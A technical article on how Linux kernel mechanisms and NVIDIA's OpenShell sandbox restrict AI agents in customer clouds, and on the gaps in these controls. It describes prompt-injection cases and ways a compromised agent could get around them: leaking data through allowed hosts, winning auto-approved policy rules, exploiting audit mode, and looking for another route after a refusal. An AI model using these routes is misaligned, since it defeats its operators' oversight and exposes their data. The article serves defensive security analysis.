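# Kernel-level enforcement of policies on AI agents in a customer's own cloud

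## What an operating-system kernel can refuse an AI agent

Kernel-level enforcement means that the kernel, the core of the operating system, allows or denies an AI agent's actions from outside the agent's own code. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run shell commands, read and write files, and open network connections. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, repeatedly gives it the task and the results of earlier steps, and turns its tool requests into commands on a machine. Many companies run such agents in cloud accounts that they administer themselves, alongside the code and data the agents work on.

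Three parties run different parts of this system. The agent vendor supplies the model and often the harness, and usually runs the model on its own servers. The customer administers the cloud account, and so chooses the machines, the user accounts, the network rules and which files the agent can reach. The cloud provider runs the hardware and the software that divides it into virtual machines. On an ordinary rented machine, the customer also configures the kernel, and so sets the controls described here. Managed agent runtimes, and sandboxes with a separate kernel such as gVisor or a microVM, divide these responsibilities differently.

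Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026), by Adel Zaalouk, describes a tension within companies between the teams building agents, who want to give them shell, file and network access, and the security team, who want to know who is watching the agents. The main worry is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a repository. One of Red Hat's examples involves "skills", packages of instructions that extend an agent called OpenClaw. VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, scanned a skills marketplace and found 314 malicious skills from a single publisher. The payload was a sentence in a README file telling the agent to send sensitive data to an outside server, so a malware scanner had no code to flag. An agent can also do damage without being attacked,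 for example by misreading its task and deleting the wrong directory, and the commands can be identical in both cases.

### System calls

Programs run in user space, where the processor keeps them away from the hardware and from one another's memory. To open a file, start another program or connect to an address, a program must make a system call. It puts the operation's number in one processor register and the arguments in others, then hands control to the kernel, which carries out the operation or returns an error code. On Linux, the usual error codes for a refusal are EACCES ("permission denied") and EPERM ("operation not permitted").

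Tigera, a company that sells security software for agents, points out in its post *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* that nearly everything an agent does ends in a system call. The harness might start a shell, which starts Python, which starts a compiled tool, but however many programs are involved, they all go through the same kernel. Linux has several mechanisms for refusing a call at that point, and they differ in what information they use, when they act and who can change them.

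### Permissions and security modules

File permissions are the oldest of these mechanisms. Every process runs under a user ID, and every file and directory has an owner and a set of permission bits. When a process tries to open, run or delete something, the kernel checks the process's user ID against the owner and permission bits. Owners can change the bits on their own files. An agent that runs under a developer's user ID can therefore do whatever the developer can do, including loosening the permissions on the developer's files.

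To delete a file, a process needs write permission on the directory that holds it, not on the file itself, according to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, the reference page for the call that deletes files. Marking a file read-only therefore will not stop a script from deleting it. Linux also splits the administrator's powers into units called capabilities, some of which let a process bypass the kernel's checks. For example, a process with the capability CAP_FOWNER can delete other users' files from a shared directory even where the directory's "sticky bit" reserves deletion to the owners.

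Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a set of decision points inside the kernel, called hooks, where additional security code can deny an operation. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright and colleagues, 2002) describes the design. Just before the kernel accesses an internal object such as a file, it calls a function in the security module, which either allows the access or forces an error. By then, the kernel has already turned the name the program supplied into the actual object. Wright and colleagues also considered checking at the system-call interface, which would have been easier to build, but rejected it because such checks are open to race conditions, may duplicate the kernel's own code and may lack the context for a good decision.

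For the most part, a module can only deny access. If the kernel's ordinary checks have already refused an access, the kernel does not consult the module. Counting attempts from the module's log may therefore miss those that file permissions stopped.

LSM adds no protection by itself, as Smalley, Fraser and Vance note in the kernel's own guide, also titled *Linux Security Modules*. An administrator has to enable a module and give it a policy. SELinux and AppArmor, the familiar modules, both apply policies that an administrator writes in advance. In Red Hat's example, a kernel with SELinux enforcing stops a compromised agent from reading the system's password file, whatever the agent's user ID. The file /sys/kernel/security/lsm lists the active modules, so it is a sensible first check when a machine's owner claims to use one.

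### Landlock

Landlock is an unusual LSM because a process uses it to restrict itself. Salaün (2026) describes three steps in *Landlock*. The process first declares which kinds of action it wants the kernel to control, and those become forbidden by default. It then adds exceptions, such as "read and execute anything under /usr". Finally, it makes a call that applies the whole set to itself. The process needs no administrator privilege to do this. It can add further restrictions, up to 16 layers, but it cannot remove any, and every process it starts inherits them. The kernel permits an access only if every layer allows it.

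A small launcher can apply the Landlock rules and then start the agent's harness or shell under them. An agent that starts without the launcher has no Landlock restrictions.

Landlock's file rules apply to directory trees and treat deleting a file, removing a directory, writing to a file and truncating it (cutting its contents short) as separate rights. A careless policy could forbid deletion and still let a script empty every file. The network rules are much cruder because they work on TCP and UDP port numbers. A rule that allows connections to port 443 allows them to every web server that listens on that port. Recent versions can also restrict which capabilities and namespaces a process may use.

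Landlock's restrictions do not cover files that the process opened before it applied them, and Landlock cannot yet control certain calls, including the ones that change a file's permissions or owner. Older kernels support fewer rights, with no network rules before version 4 of the Landlock interface and no control over truncation before version 3. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever the running kernel supports and carry on without the rest. That advice is reasonable for a desktop application but awkward for a company that has promised somebody a specific restriction, because the same launcher can give a weaker sandbox on an older machine without failing.

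By default, Landlock logs a refusal only when the program that triggered it also set up the restriction. It logs refusals for programs that the launcher then starts, directly or through a shell, only if the launcher has set a flag. When a sandbox's launcher starts a shell that runs Python, an empty log therefore proves very little until someone has checked the flag.

### Seccomp, and why it cannot filter by path

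Seccomp filters system calls. A process installs a small program as a filter, and the kernel runs it before carrying out each later call. Child processes inherit the filter. A process can add more filters, and the kernel then applies the strictest result.

A seccomp filter receives the system call's number, the processor architecture and the raw argument values. For a call such as "delete this file", the argument is a pointer, the address in the program's memory where the path begins. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter may not follow pointers, so it cannot determine whether the path stored at an address such as 0x7ffd3a10 is /tmp/junk or /srv/prod. The destination of a network connection is also passed by pointer, so seccomp cannot filter connections by destination.

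Seccomp deliberately prevents filters from reading the path, to avoid a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. If a filter could read the path, it could approve a call for /tmp/junk, and a second thread of the same program could then change the path to /srv/prod before the kernel read it. LSM hooks avoid this attack by running after the kernel has determined which object the path refers to.

Seccomp is good at blocking whole operations that an agent doesn't need, such as mounting filesystems or taking control of another process with the debugging call ptrace. Each blocked call also puts some kernel code, and any bugs in it, beyond the agent's reach. The kernel documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other controls, potentially including an LSM.

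### Namespaces and control groups

A namespace gives a process its own view of a resource. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds, including those for mount points, network devices, process IDs and user IDs. Namespaces determine in advance what exists for a process, so the kernel has no rule to check when a request arrives. If a launcher leaves the production directory out of the agent's mount namespace, a script that looks for it gets a "no such file" error. An agent in a network namespace with no outside device cannot send packets out of it.

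Creating most namespaces requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a very broad administrative capability. User namespaces are the exception and have required no privilege since Linux 3.8. Salaün points out that a process gains every capability inside a user namespace it creates, which exposes more of the kernel to attack. He also cautions that namespaces "are not designed for access-control" and offer no fine-grained restrictions. They can hide a directory from a process, but another mechanism is needed to let the process read the directory without deleting from it.

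Linux man-pages' *cgroups(7)* describes control groups as hierarchical groups of processes whose use of memory, processor time and other resources the kernel can limit and monitor. These limits stop a runaway agent from using up the machine's resources. The interface is a special filesystem, so anyone who can write to it can change the limits. A control group doesn't specify which files are forbidden, but it gives administrators a convenient way to identify the agent's processes, which the next mechanism can use.

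### eBPF and BPF-LSM

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to events such as system calls, network activity or the start of a process. The programs can keep state in shared tables called maps, so a program can take earlier events into account when it handles a later one. Before loading a program, the kernel passes it through a verifier, which rejects code that might run forever or reach outside its permitted memory. The project's own introduction, *eBPF Documentation*, is careful to add that the verifier checks safety and does not inspect what a program is for. A policy that allows everything by mistake will pass verification without trouble.

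Most eBPF programs only observe. To deny an operation, a program must attach at a suitable place, and the LSM hooks are the cleanest option; this combination is called BPF-LSM. *LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example of about ten lines that returns EPERM when a process tries to change the protection on its heap, the memory where it keeps working data. An agent policy has the same structure, with a different hook and test.

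By default such a program covers the whole system, but an administrator can also attach one to a single control group. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*, a return value of 0 normally means "allow", but for programs attached to a control group it means "deny". Copying a policy from one setting to the other without changing the return values therefore reverses its decisions.

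Loading eBPF programs normally requires root or the CAP_BPF capability. Administrators can detach the programs while the machine is running, which makes it easy to update a policy in the middle of an agent's session. It also means that a rule that was in force earlier may no longer apply, even if the machine hasn't rebooted. Landlock's restrictions on a running process, by contrast, last as long as the process does, and nobody can relax them to fix a mistake.

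### Refusing an action and killing the process

"The kernel blocked it" can mean that the kernel returned an error before a file operation started, leaving the file unchanged. It can also mean that monitoring code detected the operation and sent the process a kill signal, by which time some of the work may have been done.

Tetragon is an enforcement tool built on eBPF. According to its documentation, an operation never runs if Tetragon overrides the call's return value, but if Tetragon sends a kill signal during a write, the process will die and the data may still reach the file. If a script is deleting a thousand files one at a time, killing it on the first deletion probably saves 999 of them, but if a process is sending a password over the network, killing it after the first packet may not protect the password.

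Killing a process can prevent an operation if the decision comes before the operation runs. Seccomp, for example, can kill a process without executing the system call it made. Christiano Haesbaert of Elastic, which uses eBPF to protect containers, calls returning an error from an LSM hook the preferred method and treats kill signals as a substitute for older kernels and other processor types where that is not possible. A product that runs on a mixed fleet of machines may therefore prevent an action on some of them and only interrupt it after it has started on others.

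### Guardrails above the kernel

Most controls on agents operate above the kernel, in the harness or in a gateway that requests pass through. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these application-layer guardrails by how they work. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt or in a project file, such as "never touch production data". The model usually complies, but a planning error or a prompt injection can lead it to break the instruction. A second type is a guard model, a separate language model that reads prompts, replies or sequences of actions and flags the bad ones. Its most common form is a prompt filter. Guard models can also be wrong, because their judgments are probabilistic.

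Tool-call checks are more dependable. They apply fixed rules to each request the model sends through the harness, for example by matching the text of a command against forbidden patterns. Some also label data and track those labels from one tool call to the next. A gateway can withhold a tool altogether. In Red Hat's description, an agent cannot call a shell tool if the gateway has no route to it. Human approval belongs in this category too, because the person who clicks "allow" judges the same request that an automated check would examine.

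All of these work on what passes through the harness. Zheng and colleagues observe that once a tool is running, a subprocess or a compiled program can act without making another request that the guardrail could inspect.

### What happens when an agent runs cleanup.py

Suppose a company asks its agent to free some disk space on a build server. The repository contains a script called cleanup.py, written for a different machine. Its last line deletes /srv/prod/orders, which holds production data on this server. The agent finds the script, assumes it is the right tool and asks the harness to run "python cleanup.py".

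| Control | What it has to go on | What it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A polite request to free disk space | The request, though nothing is wrong with it |
| Tool-call check | The text "python cleanup.py" | The whole command |
| Human approver | The same text, and the script if they open it | The whole command |
| Seccomp | The number of the "delete" call and some raw values | Every deletion, or none |
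| LSM hook | The process, the file and its directory | This particular deletion |

If the command goes ahead, the shell creates a new process and calls the kernel to run the Python interpreter in it. An LSM hook runs at this point, but it is little help because the program being started is Python, which the agent needs constantly. The interpreter then opens and reads cleanup.py, which the kernel handles as an ordinary read of a text file.

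Python's library function for removing a directory tree makes a separate system call, unlinkat, for each file. According to the Linux man-pages, unlinkat can take a reference to an open directory and a name relative to it. For a file called march.db, the kernel receives the number for unlinkat, a small integer that stands for the open directory, the address of the text "march.db", and a zero for the options. Even a seccomp filter that could read the text would not find the word "prod" in it.

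The kernel resolves these values to a specific file in a specific directory. Ordinary permissions would stop the script here if the agent's user ID had no write access to /srv/prod/orders. On a build server it may well have that access, since build jobs often publish their output to such places. Suppose the launcher also applied Landlock rules that allow reading anywhere but allow writing and deleting only under /workspace. No rule on the path to march.db grants the right to remove a file, so the call fails with EACCES. Python raises an error and the script stops, leaving march.db and the rest of the directory in place.

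The agent gets back a Python traceback that ends in "Permission denied". The traceback does not identify the rule, who set it, or what the agent may do instead. Zheng and colleagues criticize existing kernel sandboxes for this, because bare error codes confuse agents. Ideally, the agent reports the problem to its user. It may instead look for another way to delete the directory, so it helps that the rule covers other ways too.

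A tool-call check that read cleanup.py could have caught this, because the script is so simple. But scripts can also take paths from environment variables, download more code and call other programs, so a check that reads the script has to predict what the program will do. It also has to ensure that nobody changes the file between the check and the run. The kernel doesn't have to make this prediction, because it checks the system call when the program makes it.

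### Effects without meaning

The kernel in this example cannot distinguish an authorised deletion from an accidental one. If the user had said, "Delete last year's orders from /srv/prod, we have a backup," the agent would write a script, the script would call unlinkat on march.db, and the kernel would receive the same values as before. A fixed kernel rule would therefore refuse both deletions or allow both. Only a check with access to the conversation can tell them apart, so it has to run in the harness or close to it.

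Zheng and colleagues concede that a rule that stops git from running does not stop a home-made program that uses the same protocol. That program's connections and writes remain visible to the kernel, however, so rules about files and connections tend to hold up better than rules about particular programs.

A further problem in a cloud account is that much of what a company cares about is not on the machine. If cleanup.py had emptied a storage bucket through the cloud provider's web interface, the local kernel would have handled a connection to port 443 and some encrypted bytes, but no call to unlinkat. Tigera, whose business is kernel-level control, says eBPF suits limits on what a process may touch, while redacting fields in an encrypted request requires a proxy that can decrypt it. The kernel can still keep the agent from reading the credentials. Red Hat warns that Kubernetes, the software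 that manages containers across a cluster, places a token in every pod by default, and that an attacker could use this token to move through the cluster. It adds that most agents don't need the token. A kernel rule can make the token unreadable, but if the agent does need it, the cloud's own permission system has to decide whether the agent may empty the bucket.

Application-layer guardrails and kernel enforcement miss different things, so there is a strong case for running both. Guardrails can compare an action with the user's request, but they lose track of the action inside a subprocess. The kernel can follow it through every subprocess on the machine but has no access to the request. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark supports the point about guardrails, since kernel enforcement caught violations on indirect paths that tool-call checks missed.

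### What has to work for the enforcement to hold

A protection's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for it to hold. For kernel-level enforcement, this set is fairly small. Zheng and colleagues include in it the enforcement code in the kernel and the policy that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that records what agents do, lists the rest: the Linux kernel itself, the hardware, the eBPF verifier and runtime, and the privileged program that loads the monitoring code. On a rented machine, the set also includes the cloud provider's virtualisation layer.

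The customer does not have to trust the model or the harness, which is the main attraction of these designs. Cui and colleagues treat the whole agent framework as untrusted and assume that it may issue malicious system calls. A correct kernel rule still holds when the vendor's code has bugs or the model follows instructions planted in a README. These designs do not claim to handle an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel itself, and Zheng and colleagues also exclude side channels, which leak information through things like timing.

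Both papers also assume that the agent does not have administrator privileges, which is the assumption a customer can most easily break. With root, an agent could detach BPF-LSM programs, load a laxer SELinux policy, raise its own control-group limits or join another process's namespaces. Landlock would be the hardest to bypass, since a restricted process cannot lift its own restrictions even as root. A process setting called no_new_privs is a partial safeguard. It prevents a process and its descendants from gaining privileges by running programs such as sudo, but it does not remove privileges from an agent that started as root. Unprivileged processes must turn it on before they can use seccomp filters or Landlock.

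In a cloud account, "administrator" can also mean someone who controls the account rather than a single machine. An agent may be an unprivileged user on its machine and still hold credentials for the account the machine belongs to. If those credentials let it copy the machine's disk and attach the copy to a new machine, it can read every file on the copy under a kernel that enforces none of these rules.

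## OpenShell, a kernel sandbox for agents in a customer's cluster

An agent's model and its tools can run in different places. In May 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced a feature called self-hosted sandboxes that lets customers of its Managed Agents service separate the two. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the loop that drives the agent stays on Anthropic's infrastructure, while the commands run on machines the customer controls or rents from a provider such as Cloudflare or Modal.

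The customer then has to secure the place where the commands run. OpenShell, an open-source runtime that NVIDIA started, does this with Landlock, seccomp and a network namespace, plus a proxy that checks network traffic. Red Hat has connected OpenShell to Anthropic's service and is building it into its own AI platform.

### How a self-hosted sandbox works

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup in which Claude runs on Anthropic's side and its tool calls run on the customer's infrastructure. When someone starts a session, Anthropic puts it on a work queue. A program on the customer's infrastructure, called an environment worker, polls the queue, claims the session and downloads its skills and stored memory. Whenever Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs the call locally and posts the result back. The worker needs only outbound HTTPS, so the customer does not have to open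 its firewall to incoming connections.

Suppose Claude is trying to find out why a payment failed and asks to run "tail -n 200 payments.log". The command comes from Anthropic, the customer's kernel opens and reads the file, and the 200 lines then go to Anthropic so the model can read them.

Anthropic is responsible for the model, the loop and the stored session, while the customer is responsible for the machine and for everything that limits what a command can do there. Red Hat's post on the integration lists isolation, policy enforcement and credential protection inside the sandbox as the customer's job. Anthropic advises customers to keep their Claude API key off the worker's host, because the agent's tool calls could read it there. The worker authenticates to its own queue with a separate environment key.

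### Does the data stay home?

Red Hat's post says that "Your data stays home" and that execution results stay on the customer's infrastructure, but it also says that "Only the sanitized results go back to Anthropic." It does not describe any step that sanitizes them. According to Anthropic's documentation, tool inputs and outputs go to Managed Agents on Anthropic's side, and session transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Sessions with self-hosted sandboxes do not qualify for Anthropic's zero-data-retention terms or for use with health data under the US privacy law HIPAA.

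The files stay where they are, but whatever the agent prints from them leaves the customer's network. In the payment example, the last 200 lines of payments.log, including any customer names, are copied into a transcript at Anthropic. Red Hat recommends self-hosting for "data that cannot leave your network", which is bad advice if the agent will read that data. Self-hosting can work if a script reads the data and returns only a count of failed payments, but the worker will post back whatever the command outputs.

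Network rules cannot fix this, because the connection that carries results to Anthropic has to stay open. A network with an exit to Anthropic's work queue is not air-gapped in the usual sense, though Red Hat suggests that the design suits "air-gapped" environments where that queue is the only permitted exit. File rules do help, because if the kernel blocks the agent from opening a file, the file's contents cannot get into the transcript. Anthropic also offers a version in which the customer runs the whole Managed Agents service, and this version can qualify for zero data retention.

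### The parts of OpenShell

Anthropic's documentation includes a script that starts a fresh container for each session. Red Hat replaced that container with an OpenShell sandbox. The worker runs inside the sandbox and executes Claude's shell commands and file operations there. OpenShell destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Red Hat tried this on a laptop with Podman, a tool for running containers, and on a cluster running OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes.

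NVIDIA (2026) names four components of OpenShell. The sandbox isolates the agent and restricts its files and processes. The supervisor checks outbound requests and handles credentials. The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and distributes their policies. The policy prover checks whether a policy's permissions stay within the limits the organisation has set.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. By October 2026, NVIDIA had completely separated the supervisor from the sandbox. The change matters for the trusted computing base because, in the old design, an agent that broke out of its restrictions would be in the same container as the program that enforced the network policy and handled the credentials.

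Red Hat credits OpenShell with "5 layers of kernel-enforced isolation". That is too generous. The controls in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, a guide to versions before 0.1, divide as follows:

| Control | What makes the decision | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the agent can read or write | Landlock, in the kernel | No |
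| Which system calls it can make | Seccomp, in the kernel | No |
| Whether traffic can avoid the proxy | The network namespace, in the kernel | No |
| Which hosts each program can reach | The proxy, in user space | Yes |
| Which HTTP requests it can send | The proxy, in user space | Yes |
| Whether a request gets a real credential | The proxy, in user space | Yes |

The kernel forces the traffic through the proxy, and the proxy decides what happens to it. A bug in the proxy could therefore let a forbidden request out even if every kernel control worked.

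### What the kernel enforces

OpenShell's default file policy makes system directories such as /usr, /lib and /etc readable, and makes /sandbox and /tmp readable and writable. Landlock blocks access to everything else. A script like cleanup.py could not read or delete /srv/prod/orders, because the policy does not list /srv.

Landlock would allow an agent to read /etc/passwd, because both Red Hat and NVIDIA list /etc as a readable directory. Red Hat's announcement of OpenShell's inclusion in its AI platform is therefore wrong to say that an injected instruction to read the file "hits a kernel-level wall". The read would do little harm, since the file belongs to the container and holds no passwords on a modern system.

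The more serious problem is that OpenShell can start a sandbox without Landlock's restrictions. In the versions that NVIDIA's guide covers, this happens under the default setting, "best_effort", if the kernel lacks Landlock or OpenShell cannot open a path in the policy. OpenShell then logs a high-severity finding. A second setting, "hard_requirement", makes the startup fail instead. Salaün's advice on older kernels leads to the same choice between starting without the restrictions and not starting, and OpenShell defaults to the more convenient option.

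The guide recommends kernel 5.13 or later, but not every such kernel includes Landlock. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShift*, a page of installation instructions, the kernels in OpenShift 4.16 to 4.18 are version 5.14 but were built without it. Under the best-effort setting, an agent on one of those machines could have read any file its user ID had permission to read. The instructions now require OpenShift 4.19, and OpenShell will not start a sandbox there if its test for Landlock fails.

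The seccomp filter blocks ptrace and the system calls for reading another process's memory, mounting filesystems, loading eBPF programs and joining other namespaces. It also blocks io_uring, which lets a program queue operations for the kernel without making a separate system call for each one, so the filter would not check each operation. Customers cannot change this list.

The supervisor applies these controls in a fixed order because each step removes something an earlier step needed. It first sets up the network namespace, which requires privileges, and the new process joins it. The process then switches to an unprivileged user, which involves looking up names in /etc/passwd. Landlock comes next, and the full seccomp filter comes last because it blocks the call for joining a namespace.

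All of this relies on a kernel that the sandbox shares with other containers on the machine. Kubernetes can map the container's root user to an unprivileged user on the host, which limits the damage if an agent escapes, but OpenShell leaves this off by default. OpenShell can also run sandboxes in small virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

### What the proxy enforces

A new sandbox can reach nothing beyond the proxy. Its network namespace has a single virtual cable, which leads to the address where the proxy listens. Some programs use the proxy because they read an environment variable that configures it. A program that ignores the variable and tries to connect directly still ends up at the proxy, because the namespace has no other route.

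The proxy passes each connection to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose engine that evaluates rules. A rule names a host, a port and the programs that may connect. The proxy identifies the program by getting the path of its executable from the kernel. The policy can therefore let GitHub's command-line tool, gh, reach api.github.com while refusing the same connection from curl.

OpenShell's hash check is weaker than Red Hat's description suggests. Red Hat writes that OpenShell "verifies its SHA-256 hash" when a program connects, and that a subprocess sending data out would be caught by its different hash. According to NVIDIA's guide, the proxy computes a program's hash the first time the program connects, and denies later connections if the hash has changed. It has no list of known-good hashes, so if someone replaced gh before its first connection, the proxy would record the replacement's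 hash and accept it. Landlock makes that unlikely for programs in /usr, which the agent cannot write to, but NVIDIA's example of a rule for a whole directory covers files under /sandbox, which the agent can write to.

In Red Hat's example, curl is blocked because its path is not in the rule, but a compromised agent can still use gh. If gh may connect to api.github.com without further conditions, the agent can use it to publish the company's source code in an attacker's repository, and both the program and its hash will be correct.

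With HTTP inspection, a rule can allow gh to read from GitHub but not write to it, or to write to only one repository. OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it, so the proxy can decrypt their traffic, read the method and path of each request, and encrypt the request again for the real server.

Two defaults weaken this protection. If a rule does not specify a protocol, the proxy checks the host, port and program, then relays the traffic without inspecting the requests. If the rule does specify one, the proxy starts in "audit" mode, where it logs forbidden requests but still forwards them. For example, if a company's policy forbids DELETE requests to an internal service, the proxy would log each one and let it through. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to check that the rules are right, then switching to "enforce", which is sensible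 as long as someone remembers to switch.

Cloud machines can usually query a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which may hand out credentials for the cloud account. The proxy refuses connections to that address and the whole range around it, even if the policy allows them. It checks the address after looking up the domain name, so an attacker cannot get around the rule with a domain name that points to the metadata service.

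### Credentials outside the sandbox

The agent often has to call services that require a key. OpenShell gives it a meaningless placeholder string instead of the real key. The agent sends its request with the placeholder, and NVIDIA says that the supervisor substitutes the real key only after the request passes the checks on network access and on the use of that key. Similarly, the agent sends language model calls to a local address, inference.local, and OpenShell adds the provider's key before forwarding them.

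This stops the agent from leaking a key that would work elsewhere, but the agent can still misuse the key from inside the sandbox. If the policy allows gh to write to a repository, a prompt-injected agent can use gh to write to it, and OpenShell will supply the credential.

Red Hat writes that a compromised agent has "nothing to exfiltrate", but the agent's files are worth exfiltrating, and so is the environment key. The worker runs inside the sandbox and needs that key to claim sessions from Anthropic. Anthropic keeps the API key away from the worker because tool calls could read it, and they could read the environment key too unless the worker hides it from them. The environment key is much less valuable to steal than the API key, but it does give access to the queue.

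### From a refusal to a new rule

When Landlock blocks access to a file, the agent still gets only "Permission denied". For blocked network requests, OpenShell's policy advisor, which is off by default, tells the agent which rule is missing and lets it request one.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* gives an example in which an agent tries to update documentation on GitHub. Suppose the policy lets gh read from api.github.com but not write to it. When the agent runs gh, the kernel sends gh's connection to the proxy, which checks that gh may reach this host. The proxy then decrypts the request and finds a PUT, which changes a file on GitHub. No rule allows this, so gh receives an HTTP 403 ("forbidden") error. The error body contains the host, port, program, method and path, the reason for the denial (a missing rule), and pointers to the next steps.

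The agent reads a skill file that OpenShell has placed in the sandbox. It can fetch the current policy and the latest refusals from a local address, policy.local, and it then submits a proposal to the same address. In NVIDIA's example, the proposal would allow /usr/bin/gh to send PUT requests to api.github.com, but only for paths under /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/. The proposal comes with a one-sentence summary of what the agent is trying to do.

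The gateway stores the proposal as pending, and the agent keeps a single request open while it waits for a decision. A developer lists pending proposals from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects each one. If the developer approves the proposal, OpenShell loads the new rule without restarting the sandbox and notifies the agent, which then retries. If the developer rejects it with a comment such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", the agent receives the comment and can submit a narrower proposal.

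OpenShell can also draft rules without the model. A separate component groups past refusals by host, port and program and proposes a rule based on them. Its proposals tend to be cruder, but an attacker who controls the agent's text has less influence over them, because no model writes the justification.

### The four automatic checks

NVIDIA's instructions state that the policy advisor "does not grant access automatically". Red Hat, however, describes an auto-approval mode for low-risk changes, in which a formal prover examines the proposed rule in place of a person. Which behaviour a customer gets apparently depends on the version and its settings. According to Red Hat, the prover makes four checks:

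| Check | What makes it fail |
|---|---|
| link_local_reach | The rule reaches cloud metadata or similar local addresses |
| l7_bypass_credentialed | A protocol the proxy cannot inspect reaches a host that has credentials |
| credential_reach_expansion | A program gains the use of credentials at a host it could not reach before |
| capability_expansion | A new HTTP method appears where the program already has credentials |

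If all four pass and the prover attaches no "security notes", the rule takes effect at once. OpenShell logs the approval as automatic.

The documentation proposal above would fail the last check because `gh` already has credentials for api.github.com and would gain PUT access. A developer would then have to review the proposal, which is the right result.

Suppose an attacker uses a web page to instruct the agent to upload the project's source code to paste.example, and the agent proposes a rule that lets curl send POST requests there. The address is an ordinary public one. OpenShell holds no credentials for it, so the three credential checks don't flag the rule, even though it exposes source code. By Red Hat's description, the rule passes all four checks, and OpenShell opens the connection unless a security note stops it. NVIDIA warns in its guide that every endpoint a policy allows "is a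 potential data exfiltration path".

A second gap is that the four checks pass when an agent asks to use an approved method on more paths. For example, once a developer has approved PUT requests for the docs directory, the agent might ask for PUT requests to the whole repository, which adds no new method, host or program. *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness checks*, a GitHub issue in the project by zredlined, describes a similar problem. A proposal can stay within an organisation's limits and still be too broad to approve automatically, for instance by asking for every path when OpenShell had refused a single request. The issue proposes a feasibility study rather than a finished control.

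An organisation can narrow the first gap by excluding hosts it does not know from the policy prover's ceiling. NVIDIA says the prover can either establish that the permissions stay within that ceiling or produce a specific action that exceeds it, for a reviewer to judge. The proof covers only the permissions as the prover models them. It can show that a rule allows only PUT requests to one repository, but not that whoever controls the repository is trustworthy.

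### Should agents propose their own permissions?

Letting an agent propose policy rules is useful because nobody knows in advance every address it will need, and a developer who is tired of refusals tends to write a broad rule. After a refusal, the agent has the exact host, method and path, so it can request a much narrower rule. The developer can judge that rule more easily than a command such as "python cleanup.py". The agent cannot approve anything itself, and the decision takes place outside its sandbox.

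But the agent that writes the proposal may be following an attacker's instructions. It can read the current policy to see which outbound connections are already allowed, write a persuasive reason for a new one, and use the comment on each rejection to improve its next proposal. NVIDIA's answer is that the developer approves the rule, and the agent's reasoning is only supporting context. That works if developers read the rule first, but someone who reviews forty proposals in a day will probably start skimming the summaries, which are the only part the attacker can write freely.

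An approved rule also lasts until somebody removes it or destroys the sandbox, so if a rule is approved for one upload, later uploads can use it too. Internal addresses have some extra protection because a developer has to make a separate change to allow them.

When a person reviews each rule, the policy advisor looks like an improvement on what most developers would do without it. The automatic mode is harder to justify for a sandbox that holds anything confidential. It would suit an agent that works only on public code, where leaking the code would do little harm and the main worry is a stolen credential.

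### The event log

OpenShell records its decisions in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events that many monitoring tools can read. NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* shows the record for a refused command, "curl https://github.com". It contains the time, the program's path and process ID, the full command line, the destination and port, the sandbox's identifier, and the fields "Denied" and "Blocked".

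Red Hat says that every network connection, file access, system call and HTTP request produces such an event. NVIDIA's list of event types includes network connections, HTTP requests, processes, logins and configuration changes, but not file access. This fits how the system works, since the proxy handles each connection and can record it, whereas Landlock refuses access to a file inside the kernel without involving the proxy. A company that wants a record of refused file reads can look in the kernel's own audit log, subject to the flag that Salaün describes.

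Customers also have to turn on the full JSON records. Log delivery is best-effort, and when the queue of 1,024 lines fills up, OpenShell drops new lines so that logging never delays enforcement. According to NVIDIA, the gateway keeps up to 2,000 recent lines per sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts or the sandbox is deleted. In Red Hat's integration, OpenShell deletes the sandbox after every session. A company that may later need the log as proof has to copy it elsewhere while the agent is still running.

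Red Hat's post refers to OCSF 1.7, but OpenShell now produces only version 1.8.0, which moved the sandbox's identity to a different field. A monitoring rule that checks the old field won't find it.

### Can an agent bypass it?

Red Hat says that a manipulated agent can bypass controls in its own environment, but that controls "at the kernel layer cannot" be bypassed. This is correct and important in one sense, because no text that the model reads or writes can persuade Landlock to allow access to a file it blocks.

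An agent can sometimes get around OpenShell. A flaw in the kernel could let it out, but most of the realistic ways around OpenShell don't require one. The agent can send data through a host that the policy allows, get a new rule approved, or make a forbidden request while the proxy is in audit mode. In older versions, it may also be running on a machine where Landlock never started. Red Hat concedes in its own post that "No single control is sufficient."

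It also says of seccomp, "The agent cannot exec unexpected binaries or change its own resource limits." But NVIDIA's list of blocked calls does not include execve, the call Linux programs normally use to start other programs. Blocking execve would stop the agent from using a shell, and seccomp cannot allow only the expected programs because it cannot filter by path.

The filter blocks memfd_create, which makes a file that exists only in memory, and a variant of execve that runs a program from an open file without giving its path. Blocking both makes it harder to run a program that leaves no trace on disk. But an agent can still compile a program, save it as /sandbox/upload and run it, because Landlock gives the agent full access to /sandbox and nothing in the documented defaults prevents this. The new program cannot connect to anything, because no network rule lists it. The proxy is therefore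 OpenShell's main protection against an unexpected program, and a rule that lists programs with a very broad pattern removes that protection.

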